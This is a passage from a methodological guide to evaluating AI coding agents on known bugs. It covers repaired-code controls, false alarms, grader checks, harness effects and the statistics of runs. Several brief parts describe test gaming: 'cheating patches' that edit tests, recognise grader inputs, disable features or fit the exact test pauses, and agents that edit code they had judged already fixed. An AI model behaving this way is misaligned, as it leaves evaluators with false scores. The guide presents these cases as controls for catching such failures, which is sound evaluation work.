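Gloaguen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 classify what Sonnet did in its runs. Given only the issue text, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before making any edits in 49% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, compared with 30% of the others. It checked the project's history in 64% of the correct runs and 31% of the others. The classifications are only moderately reliable. On 50 runs that people had also labelled, about 80% of the behaviours GPT-5.4 reported were correct, and it found 75%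 of the behaviours people had marked.

A needless edit isn't always a false alarm, because an agent may correctly find that the bug is gone and change the code anyway. When told to reproduce the bug and fix it, Sonnet identified the bug as already fixed in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it edited the code despite having identified the bug as fixed. An evaluator who wants to measure diagnosis should ask the agent explicitly whether the reported bug is present, rather than infer the answer from the patch.

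Allowing an agent to make no change can also lead it to give up too easily. In a test on 150 tasks, the researchers replaced the correct fix with a failed attempt by a weaker model, so the code still needed repair. Sonnet made no change in 70.7% of these tasks with the plain issue text, and in 81.3% when the instructions allowed it to report that the bug was absent. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. With the plain text, Sonnet repaired the code in only 8.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 5.3%, compared with 27.3% and 24.4% when they started from the original code.

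A half-repaired version is therefore a useful third condition. For the idle-session bug, the evaluator could give the agent the code with `IDLE_LIMIT` raised to 24 hours. The bug report would then have to mention a pause longer than a day, since a lunch break would no longer cause the failure. An agent that declares the problem solved because the limit is higher has been misled by a superficial fix.

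According to Gloaguen and colleagues, their main test avoids the problem of contamination, because an agent that remembers the fix gains nothing by reproducing it. Memory could still help, though, because a model that has seen the fix may recognise it in the code and conclude, without investigating, that the bug is gone.

### The repaired FreeBSD function

Small models easily detected CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw, when they saw only the faulty function, but they also often raised false alarms on the repaired version. After Fort published the detection result, a reader gave the repaired function to GPT-OSS-20b, one of the models, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All 18 runs on the faulty code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported a vulnerability.

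Only GPT-OSS-120b got every run right. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm every time, Codestral 2508 did so twice, and Qwen3 32B once. Some of the false alarms were based on the claim that a negative length could pass the new check, which is impossible because the program stores the length as an unsigned number. Fort acknowledges that the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities. A test on the faulty code alone would have given all six models a perfect score.

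In its later experiment, AISLE put models inside a scanner that read the whole 1,653-line file and reviewed each suspected flaw in five sceptical rounds. Three models were in both tests, with three runs on each version. The table shows how many of those runs reported the bug.

| Model | Function alone, faulty | Function alone, repaired | Scanner, faulty | Scanner, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
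| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The scanner produced fewer false alarms but missed the real bug more often. Including the three other models that ran only in the scanner, it detected the bug in 13 of 18 runs and raised one false alarm in 18. Both tests were small, and AISLE was testing its own approach. The two tests also aren't fully comparable, because in the scanner test AISLE counted a false alarm only if it concerned this particular flaw. The scanner could have reported other nonexistent flaws without penalty.

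### Setting up the control

The two approaches suit different tasks. If the agent normally receives a report of the symptom, it should receive the same report with the repaired code, as in FixedBench, to test whether it questions a report that no longer applies. If the agent normally reviews code without a report, it should review the repaired code without one too, as in Fort's test.

In either case, the two versions should differ only in the fix. If the repaired version contains a commit message that describes the fix, or a new test named after the bug, the agent can tell the versions apart without understanding the code. The instructions should also be identical and state that "no fault found" is an acceptable answer. If the agent is told this only when the code is sound, it can infer that there is no bug to find.

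The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as a report of the bug. For the idle-session bug, an answer counts if it claims that the trimming continues on later turns because nothing clears the flag. The same claim about the repaired code is a false alarm. If the agent finds a different, real bug in the repaired code, the evaluator should record it but not count it as a false alarm. The grader should not know which version the agent read, because a grader who knows may grade a vague answer more leniently when the bug is present.

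### Weighing detections against false alarms

Suppose an evaluator runs two models 20 times on each version of the code:

| Model | Reports on faulty code | Reports on repaired code | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 points |
| B | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 65 points |

Model A reports the bug more often than model B on the faulty code, but it also reports the bug in most of its runs on the repaired code, so a report from A is weak evidence of which version it read. B's answer depends much more on whether the bug is there. We can measure this dependence by subtracting the report rate on the repaired code from the rate on the faulty code. A model that reported the bug every time would score 100% on both versions, for a difference of zero.

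A and B also differ in how far an engineer can trust their reports. Of A's 30 reports, 18 (60%) were correct, compared with 14 of B's 15 (93%).

These percentages assume that half of the code contains the bug, but any one bug is rarely that common in real code. Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 programs and 100 of them contain the bug. At the same rates, A would report 90 real cases and 540 false ones, so only 14% of its reports would be correct. B would report 70 real cases and 45 false ones, so 61% of its reports would be correct.

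A team might still prefer A if missing the bug is very harmful. In the 40 runs above, A makes 2 misses and 12 false alarms, while B makes 6 misses and 1 false alarm. A therefore does less total harm if one miss is more than 2.75 times as harmful as one false alarm. When only one program in ten contains the bug, a miss would have to be about 25 times as harmful for A to be the better choice. That may be realistic for a bug that lets outsiders take over a machine, but probably not for one that makes a chat assistant forget the name of a project.

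## Checking the evaluation before any model is scored

Before scoring a model, the evaluator should run the finished evaluation on patches of known quality. No model is involved, so a wrong verdict must come from a defect in the evaluation. The checks that take the least effort come first, because there is no point in asking an engineer to attempt a task whose reference fix doesn't pass.

| Step | Check | Expected result | What a failure usually means |
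|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grade the reference fix | Pass | The container, the tests or the fix itself is broken |
| 2 | Grade the untouched snapshot, then a copy with only a comment added | Both fail | The tests miss the bug, or something other than the repair changes the verdict |
| 3 | Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times | Same verdicts | A test depends on timing, chance or an outside service |
| 4 | Grade the control patches | Good ones pass and bad ones fail | The tests are too strict or too lenient |
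| 5 | Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the machines and network settings of the real evaluation | Same verdicts | The infrastructure affects the verdict |
| 6 | Have an engineer attempt the task with the agent's materials | The engineer finds the cause and the patch passes | A necessary fact is missing, or the tests require something unstated |
| 7 | Run a model a few times and read the transcripts | Any failures are the agent's own | One of the defects above got through |

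### The reference fix and the untouched code

The first two steps are quick and catch mistakes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes running them on 580 tasks. The reference fix passed on every task, but one task also passed with no fix, so the researchers removed it. Arjmandi caught a defective reference patch with the same kind of check.

These checks don't show the environment an agent works in. Its terminal might run a different Python version from the grader's, for example. The evaluator can look for such problems by opening the agent's terminal and reproducing the bug there by hand.

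ExpertCrowd-SWE, the November 2026 benchmark by Vrdoljak and colleagues, is the fullest example of these checks. A task's container builds only if the reference solution scores 100% and passes every criterion individually. The untouched code and a comment-only change must both score zero and fail every criterion.

Checking each criterion separately is useful because one failing test makes the snapshot fail, which can hide another test that never fails. In a known-bug evaluation, however, the pass-to-pass tests should pass on the snapshot. The evaluator can list the expected result of every test on every version and compare the actual results with it.

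Some benchmarks repeat the grading only a few times. *RepoClean* (2026) uses three rounds and drops any task whose results change. Three rounds may miss a rare fault, because a test that fails one time in ten will pass three times in a row 73% of the time. With 30 rounds, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%. For a single bug, 30 rounds usually take very little compute.

### Control patches

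Vrdoljak and colleagues also wrote three kinds of control patch:

- Valid alternatives, which must pass (35 tasks).
- Cheating patches, which must fail (30 tasks). Some edit the tests, recognise the inputs that the grader uses, or turn off the feature under test.
- Lazy patches, which do little or nothing and must score low (42 tasks).

The valid alternatives help find tests that are too strict, a common problem in the tests OpenAI audited, and the other two kinds help find tests that are too lenient. But more than half of the 100 tasks have no such patches, and the researchers haven't yet audited the graders' verdicts on real agents' work, so it isn't clear how many errors remain.

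*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that bad control patches are useful. Its 36 tasks were built from large changes to software for training and running AI models. For each task, an AI agent wrote wrong patches that passed the official tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. Each new test had to pass on the reference patch three times in a row. It also had to fail on the original code, on every wrong patch, and on a "hollow" patch in which all the new functions exist but raise an error when called. The hollow patch exposes tests that check only whether a function exists.

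The new tests rejected 33 of the 102 submissions that had passed all the official tests. Some of those rejections may be mistaken, because the new tests had to accept only one correct patch, the reference.

If the evaluation also scores written diagnoses, the judge should be tested on control answers too. A reasonable minimum would be a correct explanation, a vague one and one that blames the wrong code.

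### When infrastructure looks like model failure

In Arjmandi's September 2026 study of harnesses, the first full round of grading produced 85 errors because a disk had filled up. Arjmandi had saved the agents' patches, so he regraded the 114 suspect runs without rerunning any agent, and no errors remained. Earlier in the study, an OpenAI account had run out of credit, which caused 72 agent errors in a row, all affecting GPT-5.5. Counting them as wrong answers would have biased the comparison against that model.

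Less obvious faults can also affect models unequally. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two agents that attempted 79 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files and unavailable tools in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. These faults may have lowered the scores, although a match doesn't prove that a fault caused the failure, and the tasks could still be solved in other ways.

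Tight resource limits also cause problems. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal. They found that even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit in some tasks, so they raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. An agent may need more than 1.5 times as long as the reference solution, since it has to find the problem before it can write the solution.

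Deng and colleagues use a grading procedure that prevents many of these errors:

1. They apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the original code in a separate container, as Dan and colleagues do.
2. They replace the test folder with the version from after the human fix, which undoes any edits the agent made to the tests.
3. They run the tests on the type of hardware that they used for the reference patch.
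4. They give a missing or unusable patch a score of zero. If they dropped these runs, a model could raise its average by giving up on hard tasks.
5. They exclude faults in the harness from the score and count them separately.

A settings file outside the test folder can also control which tests run, so the evaluator should restore those files too.

The evaluator needs to decide in advance which failures count against the agent. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives a sensible rule. An agent that uses up its budget has failed. If the network or a container breaks down, the researchers restart the run. If the grader breaks down, they rerun it on the saved result and never record its error as a failed task.

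Vrdoljak and colleagues instead exclude and rerun attempts that reach the limit on steps or output. This affected 55 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 by Grok 4.6. Their rule is more lenient toward agents that often reach these limits, and it could change a close ranking.

### Grading without a network

Cutting off the network stops an agent from looking up the fix, but it can also make a grader reject correct patches. Some projects download libraries when the tests start, so a correct patch that uses a different library from the reference fix may fail because the grader can't download that library.

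In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (October 2026) tested this by rerunning 281 patches that SWE-bench Pro had already accepted, using the benchmark's offline option. The option changed the test conditions for only 59 of them, all in Go, and it rejected none of the 59. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a low rate of wrong rejections. If the option wrongly rejected 3% of such patches, it would still reject none of 59 about one time in six.

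A second method did worse. It gave the offline grader a stored set of libraries chosen to match the reference fix. The reference fix passed on all 11 tasks the researchers selected, but the grader rejected 6 of 15 accepted patches by other models. All six passed once the researchers added the libraries those patches used. On one task, patches from three models had each added a version of a small library that the reference fix didn't need.

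The researchers picked tasks where this was likely to happen, so 6 in 15 isn't a typical rate. The simplest protection is to give the agent and the grader the same offline set of libraries and tell the agent it can't add others.

Ding and colleagues also reran 1,929 old evaluations of patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, six times each. The six reruns disagreed with each other in only two evaluations, but in 23 others, all six contradicted the original verdict. Nine of these involved tests that had to fetch a web page, which the isolated containers couldn't reach. Seven followed a change in the list of required tests. The last seven, all from one Django task, had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine.

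Repeated grading on one machine can give the same wrong verdict every time, so step 5 repeats the checks under the conditions of the real evaluation.

### A human attempt

Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, although people had reviewed the tasks, AI tools had audited them, and testers had tried to cheat on them before release. The most common defect, found in 57% of the 28 defective tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. In one task, the tests required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't mention this. A reference solution can pass such a task because its author knows what the tests require.

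Someone who knows only what the agent knows is more likely to notice a problem with a task's instructions. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they had a second engineer solve each task that had revised instructions, working from the text alone. The whole project took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, and they repaired or retired 480 tasks. This averages less than an hour per task, although AI agents did part of the audit.

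For a known bug, the engineer should get the same report, code, tools and network restrictions as the agent, and the real grader should judge the patch. There are three likely problems:

- If the engineer explains the bug correctly but the patch fails, the tests are probably too strict.
- If the engineer finds the cause within minutes, the bug may be too easy, or the report may give it away.
- If the engineer gets stuck, the bug may be unfair or just hard. The evaluator can reveal the diagnosis and ask which step the engineer could not have worked out from the materials.

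### Trial runs and failed transcripts

The last check uses a model, but the results don't count towards its score. ExpertCrowd-SWE requires its task writers to investigate if all five of their trial runs with Claude Opus 5 score zero. Anthropic similarly advises that when leading models score zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

Five zeros on a task are a strong warning in ExpertCrowd-SWE because its graders give partial credit. Only 14 of 699 model-task combinations in the final evaluation scored zero on every run. Five zeros are a weaker warning when the grader gives only a pass or a fail. Opus 5.5 never earned full marks in five attempts on 53 of the 100 tasks, so a grader that required full marks would have given it five zeros on each of them. An agent that fixes a bug 30% of the time will also fail five times in a row about one time in six.

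The trial's limit of 100 steps could also explain some zeros, since Opus 5.5 later took a median of 160 steps per run. Sometimes, though, a model scores zero because it fails a solvable task. Opus 5.5 scored zero every time on a task about cancelling queued jobs, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Trying a second model is therefore a quick way to check whether a task is solvable.

Comparing how different models fail can also reveal defects in the task. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) recommends suspecting the task first if every agent fails in the same way. Its developers found several such defects, and confirmed each one by correcting the task description and seeing the agents recover. But if a bug report draws attention to the wrong code, as in ZooKeeper-2845, several models may make the same mistake even though the task is fair.

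To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the transcripts. For each failed run, they should check whether the tools worked, whether the agent could reach the evidence it needed, and whether the grader rejected a valid answer. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) also suggests checking whether the agent failed at the part the author expected to be hard. For a known bug, the written causal chain shows where that part should be.

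Reading transcripts can reveal faults in an evaluation that greatly change the score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, which may account for some of the gain.

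Repairs can bias the evaluation if they address only the problems found in one model's runs. An evaluator who loosens every test that unfairly rejects model A may leave similar problems that affect only model B. *GameEngineBench* (2026) reduced this risk by examining preliminary runs from all 11 agents in the comparison before finalizing the tests. After any change to the task, the evaluator should discard the trial runs and return to step 1.

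### Controls for the idle-session bug

The three tests from the section on surface fixes use pauses of 61 minutes and 25 hours, and check that the intended trimming still happens. They handle most of the control patches below correctly, but they would wrongly pass a patch that resets the flag only after a pause of exactly 61 minutes or 25 hours. An agent is unlikely to write such a patch unless it has seen the tests, but it is easy to catch by adding a test with a three-hour pause.

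| Control patch | Expected verdict | Defect revealed by a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fix, which resets the flag after trimming | Pass | The container, a test or the fix itself is broken |
| No change | Fail | The tests never check a later turn after a long pause |
| Added comment only | Fail | Something other than the repair, such as rebuilding the program, changes the verdict |
| Flag recomputed on every turn | Pass | A test reads the flag instead of checking what the model receives |
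| Local variable instead of the flag | Pass | A test requires `session.trim` to exist |
| `IDLE_LIMIT` raised to 24 hours | Fail | No test uses a pause of more than a day or checks the intended trimming |
| Trimming code deleted | Fail | No test checks that a long pause still trims the history |
| Flag reset only after the exact pauses in the tests | Fail | The tests use too few different pauses |
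| Test files edited so that every test passes | Fail | The grader runs the agent's copy of the tests |

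## Comparing models fairly and measuring uncertainty

A task that passes every check can still give a misleading comparison if one model had a better harness, more time, or better luck. Evaluators can equalize the conditions or at least report the differences. To rule out luck, they need enough runs, and often enough bugs, to support their claim.

### What to hold fixed

| Condition | What to do |
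|---|---|
| Model | Record the exact version and the dates of the runs |
| Harness | Use the same version and prompt for every model, and name both in the results |
| Reasoning effort | Report the setting, and try a second one if the budget allows |
| Tools and network | Give every model the same access |
| Time and steps | Set generous limits, and report how many runs reached them |
| Tokens and cost | Record them for every run, including failures |

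Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, is hard to equalise because each company defines its own levels. ExpertCrowd-SWE (Vrdoljak et al.) tested three models at "max", three at "xhigh" and one at "high". Nobody knows whether these levels correspond to similar amounts of work, so the evaluator can only report the level and the time, tokens and money each model used.

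A limit that looks neutral can favour one model. In the same evaluation, a limit of 100 steps would have stopped most of Claude Opus 5.5's runs but probably very few of GPT-6 Astra's, which took a median of 33 steps.

Time limits raise a similar problem. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch the agent had written by then. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a passing patch. Counting those 22 runs as failures would have mixed speed with ability, so it is better to record separately whether the patch was right and whether the agent finished.

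Costs are easy to miscalculate. At each step, the harness usually resends the whole conversation, and the provider charges less for the part it has cached. Some harnesses include cached tokens in their count of input tokens, and others list them separately. Arjmandi's software added them again for a harness that had already included them. For a run that used 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, it would have recorded 1,950. He had to correct cost results he had published a month earlier.

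Comparing the total with the provider's bill is a good way to catch such errors. Arjmandi's corrected estimate came within 4% of the OpenAI bill but fell more than 25% short of the Anthropic one, probably because 58 runs had ended without reporting their usage. That gap is large enough to change which of his two Opus set-ups was cheaper.

### How much the harness matters

Changing the harness can change a diagnosis score by as much as changing the model. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex on their 120 distributed-system bugs in two harnesses. The model covered 59.5% of the causal blocks in Mini-SWE-Agent and 49.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal coding tool. That 9.6-point gap is wider than the 7-point gain from GPT-5.2-Codex to the newer GPT-5.4 within Mini-SWE-Agent.

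Part of the gap comes from how much the agent reported. In Codex CLI it named 1.6 blocks per diagnosis instead of 2.3, with a precision of 52.7% instead of 45.5%. The prompts also differed. The Codex CLI prompt asked for the "exact code blocks responsible", which may have encouraged shorter answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the older model o4-mini did worse in Codex CLI on both coverage and precision.

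Arjmandi's September 2026 study isolated the effect of the harness on repair by running each model on the same 80 tasks in two harnesses, one made by the model's developer and deepagents, which works with any model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the study was too small to exclude a real difference of several points in either direction.

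The average for Opus may also hide a difference between task types. Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower than deepagents on the 61 tasks from real codebases and 24 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so a new study is needed to confirm the difference. If the difference is real, the result on real codebases, rather than the average, is the relevant figure for a team testing a bug in its own repository.

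In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a comparison that most harness studies lack. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a typical repeat changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

No harness was best for every model. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, probably because some of the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Testing every model in the same harness can therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

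The effect can be much larger when the harness has to work around a tight limit. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens of context, the text it can take into account at once. Changing how the harness managed that text raised the number of fully solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide context window, the two versions solved similar numbers of tasks. An agent working on a bug in a large codebase with long logs may be closer to the tight limit.

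Harnesses often differ more in token use than in pass rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses and found differences of 0 to 8 points in pass rate but a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task.

Running every model in the same harness is the natural starting point for comparing them, and repeating the test in a second harness shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. A team choosing between finished products should instead run each model in the harness the team's engineers would use.

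### The same agent on the same bug

Jiang and colleagues measure how much an agent's diagnoses vary under fixed settings by counting its flaky bugs, meaning those on which block coverage varies by more than 20 percentage points across three attempts. GPT-6 Astra had 14 flaky bugs out of 120, the fewest of the 13 models they ran in Mini-SWE-Agent. Opus 5.5 had 19 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 36. A low count isn't always good, because a bug that an agent misses on every attempt doesn't count as flaky.

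Vague bug reports make diagnoses less stable. GPT-5.5's diagnoses were flaky for 12 of the 42 bugs whose reports had no stack trace and didn't mention the relevant code, compared with 2 of the 16 whose reports named a faulty function.

Attempts at the same bug seem to diverge early. On one ZooKeeper bug, two runs of the same model searched the same server logs. One run searched for messages about elections and blamed the code that manages connections. The other searched for errors and exceptions, opened the code that receives messages, and found the fault.

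*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces a similar split to a single word. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in one file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Both runs used a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Small rounding differences on the provider's machines can still change the choice. Across ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified, the gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't reliably reduce the variation.

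Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluator is measuring. One model in the study solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The evaluator should instead use the setting people will use in practice and repeat the runs.

A single round of runs may suggest a difference between harnesses that the data as a whole don't support. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks in three harnesses, and the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In a second round, one harness trailed another by 3.4 points, which looked statistically significant. When both rounds were combined, no pair of harnesses differed significantly.

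### Heelan's hundred runs

A test from May 2025 shows how many runs a hard bug can require. Sean Heelan had manually found a flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he used that flaw to test three models. Those models have since been superseded, so the counts are of little use for judging current ones, but they are unusually useful for working through the statistics.

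The flaw, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using memory after releasing it. When a client logs in again on an already valid session, ksmbd releases the record of the session's user. The code seems to rely on the next step either creating a new record or preventing anyone from using the old one, but an attacker can ensure that neither happens.

Heelan gave each model about 3,300 lines of code, which covered the login request and the functions it calls. He asked for use-after-free flaws specifically, explained what ksmbd does, and told the models to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The models had no tools and answered in one response. He ran each of them 100 times:

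| Model | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 100 |

For o3, he also reports 66 runs that found no bug and 28 false alarms. Together with the 8 successes, these add up to 102, so he must have counted two runs twice or made a small error. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions below.

He then gave o3 the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But one of the other reports described a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user out. The second flaw became CVE-2025-37899.

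From that report, Heelan also learned that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was insufficient. His fix cleared the reference to the user record right after releasing the record. The logout code already did this and was still vulnerable, because two connections can share a session, and one can use the record in the short interval after it is released and before the reference is cleared. Some of o3's earlier reports had described this problem, and others had contained the same mistake as Heelan's fix.

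### Intervals, significance and power

In a hundred runs of each model, o3 succeeded 8 times and Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 3 times, and Heelan concluded that o3 was two to three times better on this benchmark. Another hundred runs of each would probably give different counts. A confidence interval shows roughly how different the underlying success rates could be.

The familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when successes are rare. For 3 successes in 100 runs it extends below zero, and for 0 in 100 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With n runs, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

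[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The estimated true rate of finding the flaw is about 4% to 15% for o3 and about 1% to 8% for Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw, but its true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

In 200 runs, o3 and Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw 11 times, with 8 successes for o3 and 3 for Sonnet 3.7. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this probability is below 5%. The results are therefore compatible with o3 being several times better, and also with no difference.

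Other comparisons in the same data are firmer. The probability is about 0.7% for o3 against Sonnet 3.5, the oldest model, which is good evidence that o3 did better. It is about 3.5% for o3 with 3,300 lines of code against o3 with 12,000, which is reasonable evidence that the extra code made the task harder.

The evaluator can estimate the required number of runs before starting. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of obtaining a significant result if the difference is real. For two models with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per model is approximately:

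n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 8% and 3%, this gives 322, and a slightly more exact version gives about 325. Heelan's hundred runs were less than a third of that. Larger differences need far fewer runs:

| True success rates | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 8% and 3% | About 325 |
| 50% and 30% | About 93 |
| 70% and 30% | About 24 |
| 90% and 30% | About 10 |

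The smaller numbers are rough, and Fisher's test needs a few more runs than the formula suggests. Three runs of each model are too few for a significant result, because even if one model succeeds every time and the other never does, p = 0.10. With four runs of each, the same split gives p = 0.03. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 could not have reached significance if it used one run per model, however large the real difference was.

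The same test works for false alarms. In the earlier example of models A and B, the gap in detections (18 of 20 runs against 14) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), but the gap in false alarms (12 against 1) is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0004).

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how often small comparisons rank agents wrongly on a single task. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Their score was continuous, so these figures don't apply directly to a bug that an agent either finds or misses, but the order of magnitude is similar.

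The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until the difference looks significant will eventually get that result by chance.

### One success or every success

A success rate of 8% may still be useful if someone can afford to run the agent ten times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs on a bug, the standard estimate is:

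pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. For o3, with 8 successes in 100 runs, pass@10 is 1 − C(92, 10) ÷ C(100, 10), or about 58%. For Sonnet 3.7 it is about 27%. Both estimates are calculated from the original counts, which are uncertain, so computing pass@10 doesn't make the difference between the models any more certain.

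A pass@10 of 58% also doesn't mean that a user would get the right diagnosis 58% of the time. At Heelan's rates, ten runs of o3 would produce on average 0.8 correct reports and 2.8 false alarms, and somebody would have to tell them apart. Doing so is practical if a quick test can check each report. If checking one takes a day, the success rate of a single run is more relevant.

For an agent that works without supervision, the evaluator may want to know the chance that all k runs succeed. Researchers call this pass^k and estimate it as C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n runs. An agent that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs has an estimated 58% chance of succeeding five times in a row. That may be too low if an engineer will act on each diagnosis without checking it.

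The two measures can favour different models. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Jiang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. Astra was slightly ahead on average coverage, but Opus would lead by 78.4% to 76.5% if only the best of three attempts counted. Both of these leads are too small to prove much, but the choice of measure clearly matters when two models are this close.

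Repeating a run and keeping the best result can be worthwhile even when there are too few runs to rank the agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the best of three valid attempts was reliably better than a single attempt. They chose the best attempt using a separate set of flights, which served the same purpose as a trustworthy test for the bug.

### More runs or more bugs

Running a model a thousand times on one bug would measure its success rate on that bug very precisely, but would give almost no information about its success rate on other bugs. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated that scores on their 100 tasks would typically move by 0.4 to 1.9 points if they repeated the evaluation on the same tasks, and by 3.3 to 5.5 points if they used a different but equally reasonable set of tasks.

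Dan and colleagues found the same imbalance when they ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses.

A formula from Miller's paper shows how to divide a budget between bugs and runs. Suppose the evaluator runs an agent R times on each of B bugs and averages the results. The variance of that average is:

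variance = (between-bug variance ÷ B) + (within-bug variance ÷ (B × R))

Between-bug variance measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from one bug to another, and within-bug variance measures how much runs on the same bug differ. More runs per bug reduce only the within-bug term, while more bugs reduce both terms. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average.

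Take a between-bug variance of 0.16 and a within-bug variance of 0.09, which would suit an agent that finds half of the bugs overall but finds some far more reliably than others. A budget of 100 runs then gives these results:

| Bugs | Runs per bug | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

With 100 bugs, the evaluator can estimate the agent's average success rate to within about 10 percentage points. With 20 bugs, the margin is about 19 points, and even unlimited runs on those bugs would reduce it only to about 18. With one bug, the margin is so wide that the evaluator learns almost nothing about the agent's success rate on bugs in general.

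Repeating runs on the same bug is sometimes a better use of the budget than adding more bugs. A run may cost a few dollars, but a good bug can take days to prepare. A team also can't tell from one run per bug whether an agent is reliable or would succeed on a second attempt. If the team only wants to know whether a new model can diagnose one important incident, variance between bugs is irrelevant, and the team should spend the whole budget on runs of that bug.

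### Comparing models on the same bugs

If two models attempt the same bugs, the evaluator should compare them bug by bug. Some bugs are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each bug removes much of the effect of this shared difficulty. In Miller's formula, this pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two models' per-bug success rates, divided by the number of bugs.

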